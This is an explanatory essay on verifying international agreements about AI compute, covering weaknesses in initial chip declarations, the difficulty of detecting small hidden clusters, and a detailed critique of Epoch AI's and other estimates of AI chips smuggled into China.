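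Strong checks on factories don't make up for weak checks elsewhere. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a country that cheats will exploit that part. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting diversion from data centres, a 90% chance of detecting hidden production, and a 30% chance of finding chips hidden before the agreement began. A government that knows these figures will hide chips before the agreement begins, so the chance of catching it is 30%.

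### Why the first declaration is the weakest point

Every inventory balance needs an opening stock. Suppose a country has 2 million accelerators when an agreement starts but declares 1.9 million. During the next year it imports 500,000 and scraps 50,000, recording both correctly. The book inventory is then 2.35 million, and inspectors find all 2.35 million at the declared sites. The 100,000 undeclared chips never cause a shortfall, however carefully inspectors count in later years.

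A country could understate its chip total without lying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that millions of AI chips already exist and that nobody seems to have tracked them centrally, though there are uncertain public estimates. Some owners will have closed, merged or sold their equipment. Yet the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give countries 120 days to locate and inventory their chip clusters and submit a register of the monitored facilities that house them.

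It would be reasonable to let governments correct their first declarations without penalty for a limited time. Otherwise, an official who discovers 5,000 forgotten chips in the second year has a good reason to keep quiet about them. The deadline is necessary because without it a government could describe any hidden stock that inspectors found as a late correction.

Inspectors could test the first declaration against manufacturers' past sales, much as the IAEA used South Africa's operating records to check the country's uranium declaration. They would have to subtract exports, including smuggled chips, and add any chips smuggled in from abroad. But a 5% error in estimating a national stock of 2 million chips is 100,000 chips, the same as the omission in the example.

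Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million chips worldwide that Epoch AI had not linked to a named owner, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They use this remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it does not show that anyone has hidden a million chips.

Finding hidden chips by looking for buildings becomes difficult below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers or water chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that missed only four data centres in its test, all below 10 megawatts. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A 12-metre shipping container can hold 100 H100-equivalents.

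A government could therefore divide 100,000 hidden chips among 20 buildings, with 5,000 in each. The draft agreement would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, or two ordinary servers. No satellite could pick out a cluster that small, so inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and intelligence to find one.

Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but concede that existing chips would be a challenge. The problem should shrink over time if countries record all new chips properly, because old ones break down and become a smaller part of the world's computing power. For the first few years, though, a country could have a perfect record of new chips and still hide many old ones.

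### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling into China

Estimating how many chips smugglers have taken to China raises a similar problem, since nobody has a complete list of them. Epoch AI's report of April 2026 combines two estimates, one starting from chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other from the grey market inside China.

The diversion estimate begins with a list of twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, equal to about 282,000 H100s in computing capacity. The list is very uneven (its rounded entries don't add up exactly to those totals):

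| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro indictment | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | about 18,600 | about 18,300 |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the listed computing capacity. Megaspeed alone accounts for 39%, although nobody has proved that any of its 50,000 apparently missing chips went to China. Epoch AI assumed that 80% of these chips were B200s, and its figures imply that it counted each B200 as about 2.5 H100s. If all 50,000 had been H100s, they would have added only 50,000 H100-equivalents.

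The evidence for some smaller cases is much better. In one case, according to The Wire China, a company called Hao Global bought 60 circuit boards for H100s from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million. Its representative told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier took the chips from North Carolina to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Epoch AI lists 1,776 chips for the whole case, citing a plea deal as evidence that they reached China.

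Epoch AI then reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations. It assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate, with a range of 61% to 94%, and makes separate allowances for each case. Megaspeed's contribution can be as low as zero. Epoch AI also treats Megaspeed and the unnamed Company-1 in the Super Micro indictment as different companies, so it would be counting some chips twice if they were the same.

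The next step is to account for smuggling that nobody noticed:

**total diverted = diverted chips in known cases ÷ detection rate**

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals that person's earlier transactions.

The main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. To see how much this matters, suppose that 130,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases really reached China:

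| Detection rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | about 217,000 |
| 80% | about 163,000 |

The discrepancy changes the low end of the estimate by about a quarter but barely affects the middle. The 10% figure that both ranges share matters far more, because it allows for a total above one million. Epoch AI's full diversion model gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

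### The estimate from the grey market

Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found a similar number the next month. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and generally assumes that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

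If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips a year, they would sell 120,000 in total. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without these sellers. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through the market, so the number smuggled that year would be 120,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 146,000.

A few large sellers can change this figure considerably, since one selling 40,000 chips a year would equal 25 of the sellers in the example. Epoch AI raised its upper limit to 40,000 for April to July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times report of $1 billion in smuggled chips covers those months. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge. One seller reportedly sold almost $400 million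 of chips.

The grey-market model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to diversion, and estimates 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of the AI computing capacity in China at the time. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

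The combined estimate of 660,000 is closer to the grey-market figure even though diversion has more weight. Epoch AI explains that both distributions have a long tail of very high values, so averaging them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, so the combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either model.

That narrowing is justified only if the two models can be wrong for different reasons, and they aren't fully separate. Five cases, with about 9,300 chips in total, appear on both the diversion and the resale lists, and the Financial Times' $1 billion figure may include servers from the Super Micro indictment. Reporters also supplied much of the evidence for both models. A better test would be an estimate that used neither press reports nor court cases, such as a count of chips in a random sample of Chinese data centres, but China would have to allow the count.

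### How the other estimates compare

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, then extended it to 2025. Epoch AI compares their results with its own:

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
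|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk combined | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is higher than the combined figure by 23% in number of chips and by 47% in computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were newer models, partly because the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations involve many B200s.

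The similarity of these results confirms them less than it seems to, because the estimates share inputs. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS for its number of sellers that year and for most of its estimate of sales per seller. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical seller sells, all three totals are probably too high. Epoch AI's diversion list is the main new evidence, and most of that evidence comes from two unproven cases.

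SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the SMIC estimates, uses another method. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that the firm uses a model to track the production and destinations of accelerators, and estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. The estimate excludes the H20 and the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules. SemiAnalysis also says the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion, but the article cites no document supporting this.

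SemiAnalysis gave no number of chips, so the 1.5 million in the headline is Tom's Hardware's own conversion. It depends on the model and on what the 1.5 gigawatts includes:

| Assumption | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H200s at 700 watts each | 2.14 million | 2.1 million |
| B200s at 1,000 watts each | 1.5 million | 3.8 million |
| H100s at 1,250 watts each, including their share of the server | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

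The last row, which uses 10 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, falls inside Epoch AI's range, while the B200 row is more than twice Epoch AI's upper limit. SemiAnalysis may also include chips that arrived in 2026, after Epoch AI's period ends. The two estimates might therefore agree or differ by a factor of five or more, and telling which requires the chip models, the dates and a definition of the power figure. SemiAnalysis's estimate probably shares fewer inputs with the others, but outsiders can't check that unless SemiAnalysis publishes its model.

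In October 2026, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent" and called smuggling "a nonfactor", according to The Vanguard USA. It's unclear what total the percentage refers to. Half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide would be about 100,000 chips, while half a percent of China's computing capacity would be about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

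Nvidia's figure and Epoch AI's can both be right, because Nvidia's covers diversion found in court cases and Epoch AI's includes an estimate of undetected diversion. Few cases have reached a verdict, so the total that prosecutors have proved would be small even if smuggling were common. A small total therefore doesn't show that smuggling is a nonfactor. Epoch AI also can't establish from its detection rate that another 400,000 diverted chips must exist.

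Nvidia was responding to the security firm Lava, which had found 4,724 Nvidia chips, including 374 Blackwell chips, through unprotected monitoring pages with Chinese internet addresses. Lava warned that the addresses might not show where the machines were and that its finding didn't establish an export violation. The count includes only chips whose operators left a monitoring page open to the internet, so it can't confirm or refute a national estimate.

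### From a national total to a company, and back

Suppose 100 companies own 10,000 accelerators each, and a reliable estimate shows that smugglers took 3% of the total, or 30,000 chips. Each company may have lost 300 chips, or three companies may have diverted everything they bought while the other 97 lost nothing. The national total is the same in both cases, so an auditor can't use it to tell which companies to suspect.

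Citing Epoch AI's total of 660,000 as evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips would also be circular, because the company's gap is one of the inputs to that total. If inspectors found all 50,000 chips in a Malaysian warehouse, Epoch AI would have to lower its estimate, but smuggling could still be widespread.

Estimating a national total from one site is just as risky. The Malaysian data centre in the earlier example was missing 800 of its 10,000 chips, or 8%. If the country had 500,000 chips, the same rate would mean 40,000 were missing nationally. But inspectors may have chosen that site because it looked suspicious, and the 800 chips might be in storage. The calculation also leaves out chips made secretly or delivered to undeclared buildings.

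Choosing sites at random removes the bias but needs a large sample when a few sites account for most of the diversion. Suppose a country has 100 data centres with 5,000 chips each, and two of them have diverted their entire stock, a total of 10,000 chips. If inspectors visit ten sites at random and count every chip correctly, there is an 81% chance that they visit neither of the two and estimate that nothing is missing. There is an 18% chance that they visit exactly one, find 5,000 chips missing and multiply by ten to get a national estimate of 50,000, which is five times too high.
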